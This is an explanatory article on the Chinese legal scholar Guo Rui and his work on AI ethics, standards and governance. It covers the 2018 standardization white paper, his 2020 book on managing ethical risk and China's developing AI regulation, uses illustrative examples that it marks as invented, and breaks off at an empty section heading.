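# Guo Rui on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence

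## Guo Rui's career and the institutions behind the work

Guo Rui (郭锐) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on corporate law, disability rights and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He taught for years at Renmin University of China's law school in Beijing. He was among the legal scholars who put ethics into China's first AI standards documents. He wrote part of the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* of January 2018, led the drafting of a 2019 report on the ethical risks of AI, and published a book, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的伦理和治理), in August 2020. More recently he has written about AI agents, systems that take actions such as buying or trading for a user with little supervision. He is not Guo Bing, the law professor who sued a Hangzhou safari park over facial recognition.

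His position has changed over those years. The white paper called for shared principles and clear liability. In the book, Guo argued that programming cannot settle a machine's ethics once and for all, and that companies and governments should manage ethical harm as a continuing risk. He now argues that legal concepts such as agency and accountability need revision because people and machines increasingly make decisions together.

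The standards work is interesting largely because it came early. China's first regulation dedicated to recommendation algorithms took effect only in 2022. In 2018 and 2019, a company that wanted to know what the Chinese state might expect of an ethical AI system had little to read apart from documents by expert groups like Guo's.

### Career

Guo earned an LL.B. and an LL.M. at China University of Political Science and Law, then a second LL.M. in 2006 and the S.J.D., a research doctorate, in 2013 at Harvard Law School. In *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*, a fall 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, he recalled that Chinese legal education was tied to state-building, economic development and social stability, while Harvard emphasized constitutionalism, individual rights and adversarial argument. At Harvard he worked with William Alford, a specialist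 in Chinese law, the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy and the corporate lawyer Reinier Kraakman. Guo found it helpful that their political orientations differed.

At Renmin he was an associate professor. He taught corporate governance, corporate social responsibility and financial regulation, according to *Rui Guo*, a speaker profile from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. He also taught the ethics of AI and led a legal clinic on disability rights. For many years he and Alford ran a joint class in which Harvard students negotiated for the Chinese government and Renmin students represented the United States, in disputes of the kind that go to the World Trade Organization.

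Guo worked on standards while teaching. The most specific account of this work is *法学茶座|新书快递|《人工智能的伦理和治理》* (2020), a book notice on the Chinese law website 民商法律网. It credits Guo with writing the white paper's part on "safety, privacy and ethics". The notice first appeared on the WeChat account of Guo's own institute, so the institute was describing its own researcher. Later biographies describe the same two contributions in vaguer terms.

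In February 2023 Guo was still an associate professor at Renmin. The Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies' *Rui Guo*, a profile of him as a 2024–25 visiting scholar at Harvard, describes the Renmin post in the past tense, and by fall 2025 the law review's editors were calling him a former Renmin professor. Harvard Law School's *Current Visiting Scholars* lists him again for 2026–27, with Chinese law, corporate law, disability law and AI ethics as his topics. It gives an employer or profession for every other scholar, but only his two Harvard degrees for Guo. The visiting appointment is his only documented post as of late 2026.

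### Corporate law, disability law and AI

In his research on companies, Guo argues that China's company statute rests on a different logic from that of Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American corporations, and that the similarity between the two texts misleads people. He sees the conversion of China's state-owned enterprises into corporations as a political project, in which the central government negotiated with local governments and Party organs over who would control assets and decisions. The conventional view treated the conversion as a step towards a liberal market economy. Guo considers a strong Party committee inside a company part of the design, rather than the flaw in the imitation that it appears to be on the conventional view.

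He brings the same distrust of legal form to AI. State-owned enterprises have historically dominated energy, banking and telecommunications in China, but many leading AI firms are private or nearly so. Guo told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that the Party-state now has to fit these firms into its long-term strategy without stifling innovation. He also asked whose values will guide systems that make decisions or recommendations affecting millions of people. He expects companies to take on responsibilities they have never had, including managing large-scale algorithmic risk and protecting vulnerable groups from automated harm.

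That last concern is close to his work on disability, a field he had not planned to enter. He had been interested in political and economic structures until the Harvard Law School Project on Disability drew him in. Harvard and Renmin had already worked together on disability law. Harvard Law School's *HLS plays a central role in first ever conference* recounts how Alford's East Asian Legal Studies program held the first conference on law and disability in China with Renmin, the China Disabled Persons' Federation and the Ford Foundation. On the same trip, Alford helped open the country's first legal center for disabled people. The project's senior director for East Asia is also an adjunct professor at Renmin's law school and a senior fellow at its disability law clinic, according to the Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *Fengming Cui*.

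Guo mostly draws on this field for a way of questioning reforms, by asking who benefits and whose voices are missing. Some of this approach is visible in a February 2023 workshop he co-chaired on the legal and ethical problems of large AI models. The participants in Microsoft's *The Workshop on Legal and Ethical Governance Challenges Faced by Big Models* (2023) included machine-learning researchers from Tsinghua University and ETH Zürich, but also Cui and Cai Cong, a visually impaired researcher and partner in China's largest organization of disabled people. Guo was one of several organizers, so the choice of participants was not his alone.

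Guo drew most of these connections in 2025, looking back over his career. They are good evidence of how he understands his work now, but weaker evidence of what he had in mind when he drafted text for a standards committee in 2018.

### The Future Rule of Law Institute

Guo was a researcher at Renmin University's research institute on law and technology (未来法治研究院). Its Chinese name translates as Future Rule of Law Institute, but the university's own researchers have tended to call it the Institute of Law and Technology in English. Guo also directed the Center for Social Responsibility and Governance, which Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)* places within the institute. As a corporate lawyer, he taught both subjects in the center's name. The institute publicized his book when it came out.

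Much of his public activity on AI took place outside the institute. On 17 June 2021 he gave a lecture on the ethics and governance of AI, "The Remorse of King Midas", in Hong Kong Baptist University's *Lecture Series in AI Ethics & Ethical AI* (2021). The 2023 workshop was a Microsoft event. *Legal and Ethical Governance Challenges Faced by Big Models Workshop* (Microsoft, 2023) lists Guo and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia as its chairs, and Guo as host of the panel on misuse, which had misinformation, social polarization and injustice as its subjects. The disability clinic and his regular courses were part of his teaching at Renmin, and there is no good reason to count them as programs of the institute.

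Others besides Guo worked on AI at the institute. Zhang Jiyu, its executive director in 2023, holds a doctorate in computer science from Peking University and teaches intellectual property and digital law at Renmin. *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2021), which she wrote with two co-authors from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, reviewed the ethical risks of AI and proposed a response that combined education, ethical norms, technical tools, legal regulation and international cooperation. Zhang listed the law school as her affiliation, so the article is a colleague's research and not an official position of the institute.

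### How China makes a standard

A standard is a technical document that sets out how to build, test, label or manage something. Chinese national standards carry the letters GB when they are mandatory and GB/T when they are recommended. China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, lays down the procedure for each. For a recommended standard, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves a proposal as a project. A technical committee of experts from companies, research institutes, universities and government then organizes the drafting, collects comments and reviews the text, and the SAC publishes the standard. For a mandatory standard, central government ministries make the proposal and organize the drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the standard or authorizes another body to do so.

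Within this structure, Guo was a member of two subcommittees of the national committee for information technology standards, one on AI and one on user interfaces. He was also lead expert for research on ethics in the SAC's AI working group, which published the 2019 report. People hold these expert roles alongside their ordinary jobs, and some members came from outside universities and state bodies. For example, Yan Luo, a partner at the American law firm Covington & Burling, served as an expert in China's standard-setting group for AI and ethics.

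A separate committee, TC260, handles cybersecurity and data security. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a practitioners' guide from mid-2026, says the committee has become very influential in AI. The field has grown a great deal since Guo's first contribution. In 2025 alone, the SAC issued 27 national standards related to AI.

The 2018 white paper did not go through this procedure. The China Electronics Standardization Institute compiled it with some 30 companies and universities to survey the technology and the standards that China would need. Like the 2019 report, it has no legal force. The table shows the status of such documents.

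| Type of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative measures | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Binding on the activities they cover | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding in specified areas | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content |
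| Recommended standard (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary, though regulators use it as a benchmark | GB/T 35273, on personal information security |
| Ethical guideline or governance framework | Ministries or expert committees | Not binding | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) |
| White paper or research report | Research institutes or expert groups | Not binding | The 2018 white paper and the 2019 ethical risk report |

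The texts in the lower rows have more influence than their legal force suggests. Regulators and companies often refer to recommended standards when judging whether a firm has complied with the law, so firms have a practical reason to follow them. Non-binding texts also influence later rules. TC260's framework, which the committee revised in September 2025, has influenced both administrative measures and technical standards, according to Legal 500.

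Ethics has become a higher regulatory priority. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that requires the state to promote innovation but also tighten its oversight of ethics, risk and security. The article contains no detailed duties for companies. Those came in March 2026, with trial measures on ethics review. Organizations must now set up internal ethics committees to review most AI activities. Certain high-risk projects, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings and systems that can influence human behavior, may also need review by outside experts. Legal 500 attributes the measures to a concern that the earlier ethical guidelines had no enforcement mechanism and made no institution accountable.

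Guo worked on these questions inside the standards system several years before ethics review became a legal duty. It would be a stretch to credit Guo's documents with this result, since many Chinese bodies were writing AI ethics guidance by 2019, and a resemblance between an early report and a later rule does not prove that one led to the other.

### The state of AI legislation

China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive one. Caixin's report mentions neither a draft nor a date. According to Legal 500, the authorities had not published an official draft as of mid-2026.

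Several unofficial drafts exist that are easily mistaken for government texts, but none has legal effect. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law with a dedicated AI regulator and licenses for high-risk activities. A group at China University of Political Science and Law proposed rules graded by risk and a fuller system of liability. A Zhejiang University version followed in October 2026.

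China regulates AI through general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and through narrow measures for particular technologies, rather than through a single statute. The measures now cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services, content labels, ethics review and, since July 2026, AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration enforces many of them. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing registrations or labels.

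Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends this order of work in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He argues that AI applications differ so much between industries that a general law could end up as empty principles, while narrow rules and court cases give lawmakers the experience they will need to write a later statute. In the same interview, Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, puts more weight on an overall framework. He wants legislation to identify the values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, and to specify who decides what and by which procedure.

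The official plans are consistent with either view. On 11 May 2026 the State Council published a legislative plan that calls for faster progress on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to review such a law, published its plan the same day. It lists AI legislation as a project for research and drafting, with review to follow as circumstances allow. At the session that closed on 6 November, the committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

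Zhi told Legal Daily that one task for the next three to five years is to draw clear lines of responsibility between the developers, providers and users of an AI system. Guo's standards work began with this subject.

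## Principles and liability in the standards documents of 2018 and 2019

Guo's institute credits him with the white paper's part on safety, privacy and ethics, but the paper itself is credited to institutions. The full translation by CSET (2018), a research center at Georgetown University, lists the China Electronics Standardization Institute as the "compiling unit" and a department of the Standardization Administration as the "guidance unit". *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) lists 30 contributing organizations. Five are universities, including Renmin, and 21 are companies, including Huawei, Tencent and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic.

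The text is therefore evidence of a position that Guo helped a committee state. Some sentences may be his word for word and others may be compromises with engineers or officials, but the credits do not show which. The institute's new edition of July 2021, as given in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), does name nearly a hundred individual contributors, but Guo is not among them. Its table of contents no longer has a section on ethics.

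The ethics section of the 2018 edition, numbered 3.3, takes up about three pages. The drafters begin with trust, arguing that AI can develop only if the public believes its benefits far outweigh its harms. On this view, safety, ethics and privacy are conditions for the industry's growth as well as goods in themselves.

### Safety and the comparison with nuclear technology

Jeffrey Ding's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the section, begins its argument about safety with automation. Once someone starts an AI system, it can keep making decisions without further instructions, and its designers may be unable to predict the risks.

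The drafters then compare AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear program needs heavy infrastructure, whereas people with the right skills can build AI anywhere with computers and the internet. Outsiders cannot track an AI program while it runs, and nobody can easily control how far or how fast it spreads. The drafters conclude that traditional means of control will not work, so regulators have to make sure the technology itself meets ethical requirements.

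This comparison holds only in part today. Training the largest models now takes enormous data centers, which are expensive and hard to hide. But once a developer releases a model for download, others can copy and adapt it with far less equipment, which is close to the situation the drafters described.

The drafters next argue that, because what an AI system does depends partly on its initial settings, its design goals should fit the interests, ethics and morals of most humans. They expect such a system to make "relatively safe decisions" even when its environment changes. This is optimistic, since a hospital could give a scheduling system the popular goal of shorter waiting lists, and the system could reach it by turning away the patients who take longest to treat. Designing for "most" humans also gives little protection to a minority whose interests differ, and the drafters propose no procedure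 for finding out what most people want. Guo's book, two years later, is hard to reconcile with this passage because it rejects the idea of settling a machine's ethics in advance.

Besides relying on design, the drafters want specific rights and obligations for developers, for manufacturers or service providers, and for end users. They also note that the people behind a single AI technology may come from countries with no common rules, and they want China to promote universal rules.

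### The principles of human interests and liability

The white paper contains two ethical principles, human interests and liability. Ding and colleagues count four, and MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report from a German research institute on China, counts three. The drafters place transparency and "consistency of rights and responsibilities" under liability. Transparency there serves to establish responsibility, since someone has to know how and why a system made a decision before anyone can settle who should answer for it.

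The principle of human interests, which almost anyone could accept, makes human welfare the final goal of AI. It includes respect for human rights, benefit to the natural environment and the reduction of technological risk. The drafters want governments to teach people about AI ethics and safety, guard against abuse and watch for biased decisions.

The principle of liability is more detailed. Under it, the developer, or the department in charge, should be accountable during development. Developers should therefore be able to explain why a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, produced a particular output. They should be open about where their data came from, since a data set that appears to have no problems can still contain prejudice. They should also consider what may go wrong when several AI systems work together.

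The drafters want a reasonable system of liability and compensation for products already in use. Under the principle of "consistency of rights and responsibilities", companies should keep the necessary business records, accept supervision of their algorithms and submit commercial applications to reasonable review. In exchange, they may protect their core parameters as intellectual property or trade secrets.

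The drafters write that neither business nor government had fully carried out the bargain, that engineers tended to ignore ethical issues, and that the industry had not balanced trade secrets against transparency. This is a fairly candid admission, given that many of the contributors were companies.

The white paper calls for a clear system of liability but does not design one. It does not choose between liability for fault and strict liability, under which a company pays for a harm even if it took proper care, or specify who must prove what caused the harm. This omission is serious because the makers of a neural network often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. If victims have to supply that explanation, the harder a system is to understand, the better protected its maker is. A court could avoid that result by making the company prove that its system was not at fault, but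 the white paper contains no such rule. Guo recognizes in later work that AI agents make the problem even harder.

### The university admissions example

The drafters illustrate bias with a university that uses machine learning to assess applicants. They warn that if the old admissions records reflect discrimination against women, the software may make it worse through repeated calculation and create a vicious cycle. They give no numbers, so the figures below are invented to show how this could happen.

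Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply each year for 200 places, and that marks in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. On marks alone, the university would admit 100 men and 100 women. But the admissions panel habitually treats a man's mark as if it were 8 points higher, so it admits 120 men and 80 women. The university trains a model on these records, and the model learns to add the same 8 points.

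If the university follows the model, it will admit 120 men and 80 women every year, and the bias will persist without growing. The bias grows if the panel still makes the final choice and, out of habit, adds 8 points to scores that already include the model's 8. If the university then retrains the model each year on the latest results, the model learns the larger preference and the panel adds to it again.

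| Year (invented figures) | Total preference for men, in points | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 8 | 120 | 80 |
| First year with the model | 16 | 140 | 60 |
| Second year | 24 | 160 | 40 |
| Third year | 32 | 180 | 20 |

In the first year it uses the model, the university rejects a woman with 85 marks and admits a man with 75, although nobody on the panel has become more prejudiced. The panel may even believe that an objective score now supports its judgment.

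The principle of human interests would give the university a reason to look for this pattern and correct it, even though the model accurately predicts the panel's past decisions. Transparency would require the developer to disclose that it trained the model on those decisions, and be able to show that an applicant's sex had changed the score. Under the consistency of rights and responsibilities, the university would keep records of scores and outcomes and let a reviewer examine them, while the company that sold the software could keep its core parameters secret. The reviewer could detect the bias from the records alone by comparing the scores of men and women with equal marks.

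It is difficult to decide who should compensate the rejected woman. The developer trained the model on biased records, but the university supplied those records and its panel kept adding points. The white paper requires a clear answer but leaves that to future law to provide.

Deleting each applicant's sex from the records would not reliably solve the problem, because a model can often infer sex from other details, such as attendance at a girls' school. The drafters' case on privacy also depends on this ability to infer.

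### Consent and the algorithmic agent

Privacy rules commonly rely on consent to limit what information a company may collect about a person and for what purposes. The drafters argue that AI undermines this in two ways. A company can derive private facts from public data, including facts the person never agreed to disclose. It can also use one person's online behavior and relationships to learn about friends, relatives and colleagues, who may not have agreed to anything.

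Asking for consent more carefully would not solve either problem. The drafters therefore want law and standards to regulate how data is collected and used, whether or not the person has consented. They want rules on using AI to infer more than people agreed to reveal, and procedures that designers can follow to protect the people whose data is used.

The drafters also apply the argument to the state. AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data, which can improve public services, but they ask for "sufficient attention" to the harm that departments and individual officials could do with it. The warning is mild, and the preface to the same white paper describes AI, in CSET's translation, as able to help humanity "promptly grasp changes in collective consciousness and psychology" and to improve social governance. The white paper does not consistently treat such monitoring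 as a danger, and Chinese law did not move far toward doing so over the next few years. MERICS found in 2021 that the emerging data rules restricted companies but left the government with almost unlimited power to use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement.

The most original proposal in the section is the "algorithmic agent", a program that would manage a person's consent. It would set different permissions for different situations and could refuse to share information. For example, it might let a hospital use someone's medical history for treatment but refuse the same data to an advertiser. The agent is meant to let people control their data without withdrawing it from use altogether.

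The idea addresses one weakness of consent, that nobody can read and reconsider every request. It does much less about inference, because an agent can withhold its owner's data but cannot stop a company from drawing conclusions about the owner from what a colleague has shared. The agent would also need to know a great deal about its owner, so the company running it would itself become a privacy risk. The drafters do not discuss who would supply such agents or answer for their mistakes.

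### The absence of civil society

Ding and colleagues published their critique with the translated excerpts in June 2018. Their main objection was that most of the drafters came from private companies and a government institute coordinated the work, while major civil society groups were absent. They contrasted this with the United States, where the AI Now Institute, the Partnership on AI and a research community on fairness in machine learning were leading similar discussions.

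The objection holds, although the contrast is a little too neat, since large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. The white paper's list of 30 contributors includes no consumer group, trade union or organization of disabled people. It therefore does badly on the test of whose voices are missing, which Guo takes from disability law. The absence also affects the substance, because a company and a regulator can settle how much of an algorithm should stay secret without hearing from the person it rejected, who has the strongest interest in the answer.

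Later research supports this. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes a fairly stable group from government, universities and companies, led by government actors. People outside the group had some influence, mostly through public anger. MERICS reports that the face-swapping app ZAO caused outrage over privacy in August 2019. Regulators ordered the company to take corrective action, and rules requiring labels on such content soon followed. The public had this influence after a product had caused offense, which is no substitute for a seat on the drafting committee.

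In April 2018 a Chinese delegation presented the white paper in Beijing to the first meeting of SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards. A senior director at Huawei became the subcommittee's chair, while the American National Standards Institute won its secretariat. Ding and colleagues worried that if China gained influence over such bodies, policy could tilt toward government-driven technical organizations and weaken independent voices. They also saw commercial motives, because a company whose patents become part of a standard can collect royalties from everyone who uses the standard.

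They still found merit in the text. They called its discussion of data privacy "thoughtful and at times frank", and credited the drafters with admitting that the existing definition of consent did not go far enough. They also noted technical detail, including a proposal to change how neural networks represent and compress data so that platforms could exchange it without exposing personal information. They saw the privacy section as reflecting a real conflict between public demand for limits on companies and the government's fear that strict rules would slow AI down.

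### The 2019 risk report and the national principles

The ethical risk report of 2019 is much harder to assess. MERICS lists it on a timeline of Chinese documents on AI ethics, with its title and the national standardization group that issued it. The institute's analysis concentrates on three other texts, which it calls seminal. The title and issuer don't show which principles the report adopted, how it classified risks or what it advised, and these should not be inferred from the white paper.

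The Ministry of Science and Technology issued one of the three seminal texts, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, in 2019. MERICS called it the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics at the time. Its eight principles concern harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safe and controllable systems, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and governance that can adapt quickly.

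The national expert committee on AI governance published the Ethical Norms for a New Generation of AI on 25 September 2021. According to the science ministry's notice, the document has six basic requirements: to improve human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. The document also has 18 specific requirements for people and organizations that manage, develop, supply or use AI.

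All three texts put human welfare first. In DigiChina's *Translation* of the Governance Principles, AI development should begin from the aim of enhancing "the common well-being of humanity", which is close to the white paper's principle of human interests. Responsibility and privacy also appear in all three. Both later texts give fairness its own heading, whereas the white paper treats it as one concern under human interests. Neither later text has a heading for transparency. The Ethical Norms also cover management, which includes planning, lawmaking and writing technical standards, so they apply to officials and standards committees as well as companies. The white paper divides duties only among developers, manufacturers or service providers, and users.

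The likeness between the later documents and the work of Guo's committee is weak evidence that the committee influenced them. Danit Gal, a technology adviser to the UN Secretary-General, found that Chinese AI principles largely align with those in the rest of the world, so a shared concern for welfare, privacy and responsibility could have come from many places. MERICS saw a close resemblance between the Governance Principles and European guidelines. The preamble to the Ethical Norms presents them as a way to carry out the Governance Principles and the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and does not mention the white paper.

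Documents can also use similar words for different commitments. MERICS warns that a reference to human rights in the Governance Principles does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and the same caution applies to the white paper. "Harmony" is more ambiguous. China Daily's English version of the Governance Principles includes harmony between humans and machines, which MERICS thinks may hint at preparing society for more monitoring. But MERICS also reports that Zeng Yi, a member of the ministry's committee, draws the idea from Chinese philosophy and means a relationship that benefits both sides. The political limits are plainer in the later draft rules on ethics review. In CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, review committees would have to confirm that a technology neither endangers human life nor undermines the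 social order led by the Communist Party.

By 2021 Chinese institutions had many principles but few ways to apply them. MERICS found that only a handful of companies had turned their commitments into procedures. One was Megvii, a facial recognition company whose ethics committee was supposed to investigate problems and advise the board. However, one of the committee's listed members said he had never joined. Guo had been urging companies to set up ethics committees, and MERICS described him as a scholar who wanted to turn ethical guidelines into a working system of governance.

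## Managing ethical risk instead of coding morality

Guo sets out his plan for such a system in the last chapter of his 2020 book, where he turns from programming morality into machines to continuously managing risk.

The publisher's description, reprinted in the 2020 book notice, starts from the claim that AI is unique in its "autonomy". Here the word means only that AI is deeply involved in human decisions, either because of how the technology works or because of the role people give it. For Guo, this makes AI different in kind from a tool. However, a crude formula is also involved in lending decisions if loan officers never overrule it, and credit scores played this role long before machine learning. AI may therefore differ from older technology only in degree, but it is still useful to ask how far people defer to a system in practice.

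Zhang, Zhang and Tan, who cite the book, classify present-day AI as a tool because it has no free will and so cannot bear responsibility. The two views are compatible if a machine can shape a decision without being able to bear responsibility for it.

The book's introduction opens with "anachronistic" ethics and a crisis of ethical knowledge. It then covers an "ultimate dilemma" of AI ethics and the defects of the moral algorithm, an attempt to write ethical rules into a machine so that it makes the right choice by itself. The next topics are ethical risk management and then "the game we cannot leave". Seven chapters follow, each on one case. The description and contents list give the order of topics but do not explain what the ultimate dilemma is or exactly why Guo thinks moral algorithms fail.

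| Case | Subjects in the chapter's headings |
|---|---|
| Targeted marketing | The commercial value of personal data; using data to charge regular customers more; privacy and moral agency |
| News recommendation (Toutiao) | Ethical risks of recommending content; algorithms and the diversity of society |
| Financial risk control | Problems of fraud detection; overconfidence in automated controls; what technology cannot do and society can |
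| Self-driving cars | The trolley problem; machine decisions and who answers for them |
| Sex robots | The robot as a control system; grounds for regulation; the master–slave debate |
| Public decisions | Predictive policing; facial recognition; the habit of simplifying |
| Courts | Problems with current uses; whether algorithms will replace judges |

In most of these cases, software shapes a choice that people would otherwise make without it, such as what to read, whom to lend to or when to brake. The sex robot fits this description less well, because that chapter's headings concern control and the relation between person and machine.

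### The self-driving car

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the self-driving version, a car cannot stop in time and must hit one person or another. A moral algorithm would specify in advance which person the car should hit.

Chinese philosophers disagree about whether self-driving cars need a moral algorithm. Li Dashan argues in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法* that a self-driving car should be an expert driver, and that it needs software that recognizes traffic rules so that it can drive safely, efficiently and comfortably. Li thinks adding a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which aims at the best total outcome, is neither necessary nor feasible and would make the car a worse driver.

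A car's ordinary settings can determine whether it hits someone, as an invented example shows. Suppose a child steps into the road 18 meters ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 meters per second squared. The car's stopping distance is its speed times its reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. At 40 kilometers an hour, it stops in about 14 meters and misses the child. At 50, it needs about 21 meters, so it hits the child at roughly 22 kilometers an hour. The company made the important choice when it set the car's speed for that kind of street, probably by weighing the risk against travel time.

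Zhang, Zhang and Tan interpret the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona similarly. They say that the sensors worked but that, for passengers' comfort, Uber had designed the system to ignore obstacles it classified as things like leaves or plastic bags.

Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun, in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法吗？*, defend the moral algorithm against Li. They don't count obeying traffic law or pleasing the user as morality. They argue that a true moral algorithm would reduce accident losses, clarify who is responsible and help the public trust the cars. They want the government to impose one standard on the whole industry and to settle its content through wide discussion.

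Their position is strong because a car that must crash in one of two ways will do so whether or not anyone has written a rule for the choice. Without a common rule, a manufacturer could also quietly favor the people who buy its cars.

Discussion may not produce a usable rule, however. *自动驾驶价值敏感设计与伦理原则排序的实现机制* (2026) acknowledges that values coded into a car without a ranking will conflict in extreme situations. It proposes a strict ranking, in which a higher principle always overrides a lower one. If that were applied literally, a car that ranked human life above travel time would never drive, because every journey adds some risk. Engineers could set a level of risk below which travel time counts. But then someone has to choose that level, check whether the cars stay within it and revise it after accidents, which is risk management. A mandatory crash rule may still be worth having for the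 rare case it covers.

### The news feed

Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, selects articles for each reader. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader's feed starts as half public affairs and half celebrity news. She opens 10 percent of the public-affairs articles and 12 percent of the celebrity ones. Each week the system sets each topic's share of the feed to its share of the previous week's clicks. The ratio of celebrity news to public affairs grows by a fifth every week. Celebrity news fills 67 percent of her feed after four weeks, 86 percent after ten and 97 percent after twenty, although her tastes have not changed.

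An inspector who approved the feed at launch would have seen a perfectly balanced mix of topics. Under ethical risk management, the company would keep measuring the feed after launch. It could track the largest topic's share of each feed and require staff to act when that share passes 70 percent, which happens in the fifth week here. Staff might reserve some places for other topics, then check whether the reader opens those articles or scrolls past them. They would also have to look for side effects, since sensational stories about politics could keep the share below the limit but make the feed worse.

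Guo's chapter headings mention the diversity of society, which is harder to measure. A million readers could each have a narrow feed and still differ so much from one another that the app looks diverse as a whole.

To choose an indicator, a company also needs some view of what counts as harm. Someone who loves celebrity news may find the 70 percent limit a nuisance, and a government could use the same controls to steer what people read. The most serious difficulty for Guo's approach is that deciding what to measure raises the same ethical disagreement that troubles the moral algorithm.

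Chinese law has since settled a few of these choices. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Services must let users switch off personalization and must explain the basic logic of their recommendations. They may not use customers' preferences and habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment.

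The pricing rule directly addresses a problem in Guo's marketing chapter. The switch does less to remedy the narrowing feed, because it doesn't help readers who leave personalization on.

### Indicators, practices and committees

The book's ninth chapter covers indicators of ethical risk, best practices for managing it, and ethics committees, using companies as the example. Zhang, Zhang and Tan cite pages 190 to 195 in recommending that research institutes and companies set up committees to lead the assessment, monitoring and real-time handling of ethical risk throughout design, development and use.

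A Beihang University journal article, *人工智能的伦理风险及其治理*, reaches much the same conclusion. It examines targeted marketing, self-driving cars and news recommendation, distinguishes risks that come from algorithms, data and applications, and recommends "continuing risk management" (持续性风险管理). The distinction is useful because better data will not help if the problem is what a customer uses the system for. The journal's page names no author, and the resemblance is not enough to attribute the article to Guo.

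### Machines that learn values

Guo's criticism of moral algorithms is easiest to accept if a moral algorithm is a list of rules, but many researchers who want to build values into machines no longer rely on such lists. Xia Yonghong (2025) surveys their methods in *人工智能伦理治理范式*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished writing values as explicit rules from letting a machine infer them from human behavior and culture. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and keep learning from what people do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they approve of.

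These training methods have an advantage over any committee because they affect every answer a chatbot gives, and it may give millions between two committee meetings.

Xia still doubts that alignment with human values can succeed. People in the same society hold conflicting moral views, those views change, and a machine trained on one set could push minority values further aside. He also argues that much human common sense is practical skill that nobody has written down, so a machine without a body cannot acquire it. Language models have weakened the second argument, since they usually understand what an ordinary request leaves unsaid, but the argument about conflicting values still holds.

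Xia illustrates the danger of literal obedience with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. The title of Guo's 2021 Hong Kong lecture also refers to Midas. A company that trains a model on human feedback still has to find out what the model learned and how it behaves after release. Guo's approach therefore gives good reason to think that training is not enough, but no reason to skip it.

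### Law or self-regulation

Wang Yanyu took a bleaker view of company ethics in *人工智能风险研究*, published in the same month of 2020 as Guo's book. He listed the failure of ethical constraints and of corporate self-regulation among the reasons existing governance would struggle to contain future AI risks. This readily supports putting binding law first. A committee works for the company whose product may cause the harm, and its caution may lose the company sales to a less careful rival. A law binds the rival too, and it can give an injured person a claim. The 2023 model law by Chinese scholars, which includes a regulator and licenses, is an attempt to provide such a law.

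Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓) makes the opposite case in *分布式AI治理* (2025). She argues that regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the organizations involved, and that lawmaking takes much longer than technical change. She proposes "distributed" governance, in which groups of organizations follow common rules and use technical means to verify that they can trust one another. Reputation and competition would give organizations reasons to join. She keeps a role for state power where AI causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values.

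Guo sees a role for both ethical risk management and law. The white paper he helped write called for clear liability, and the book's conclusion ends with a part on the role of law. In his 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, he still expected companies to manage large-scale algorithmic risk. Wang Shao's *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐* suggests combining the two through tolerance for error at the design stage, joint ethical and legal supervision in use, and proportionate liability after harm. Combining them seems the better course because an ethics committee can catch problems that no statute describes, such as a feed that narrows what users see, but only a court can order the company to pay.

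### SenseTime's committee

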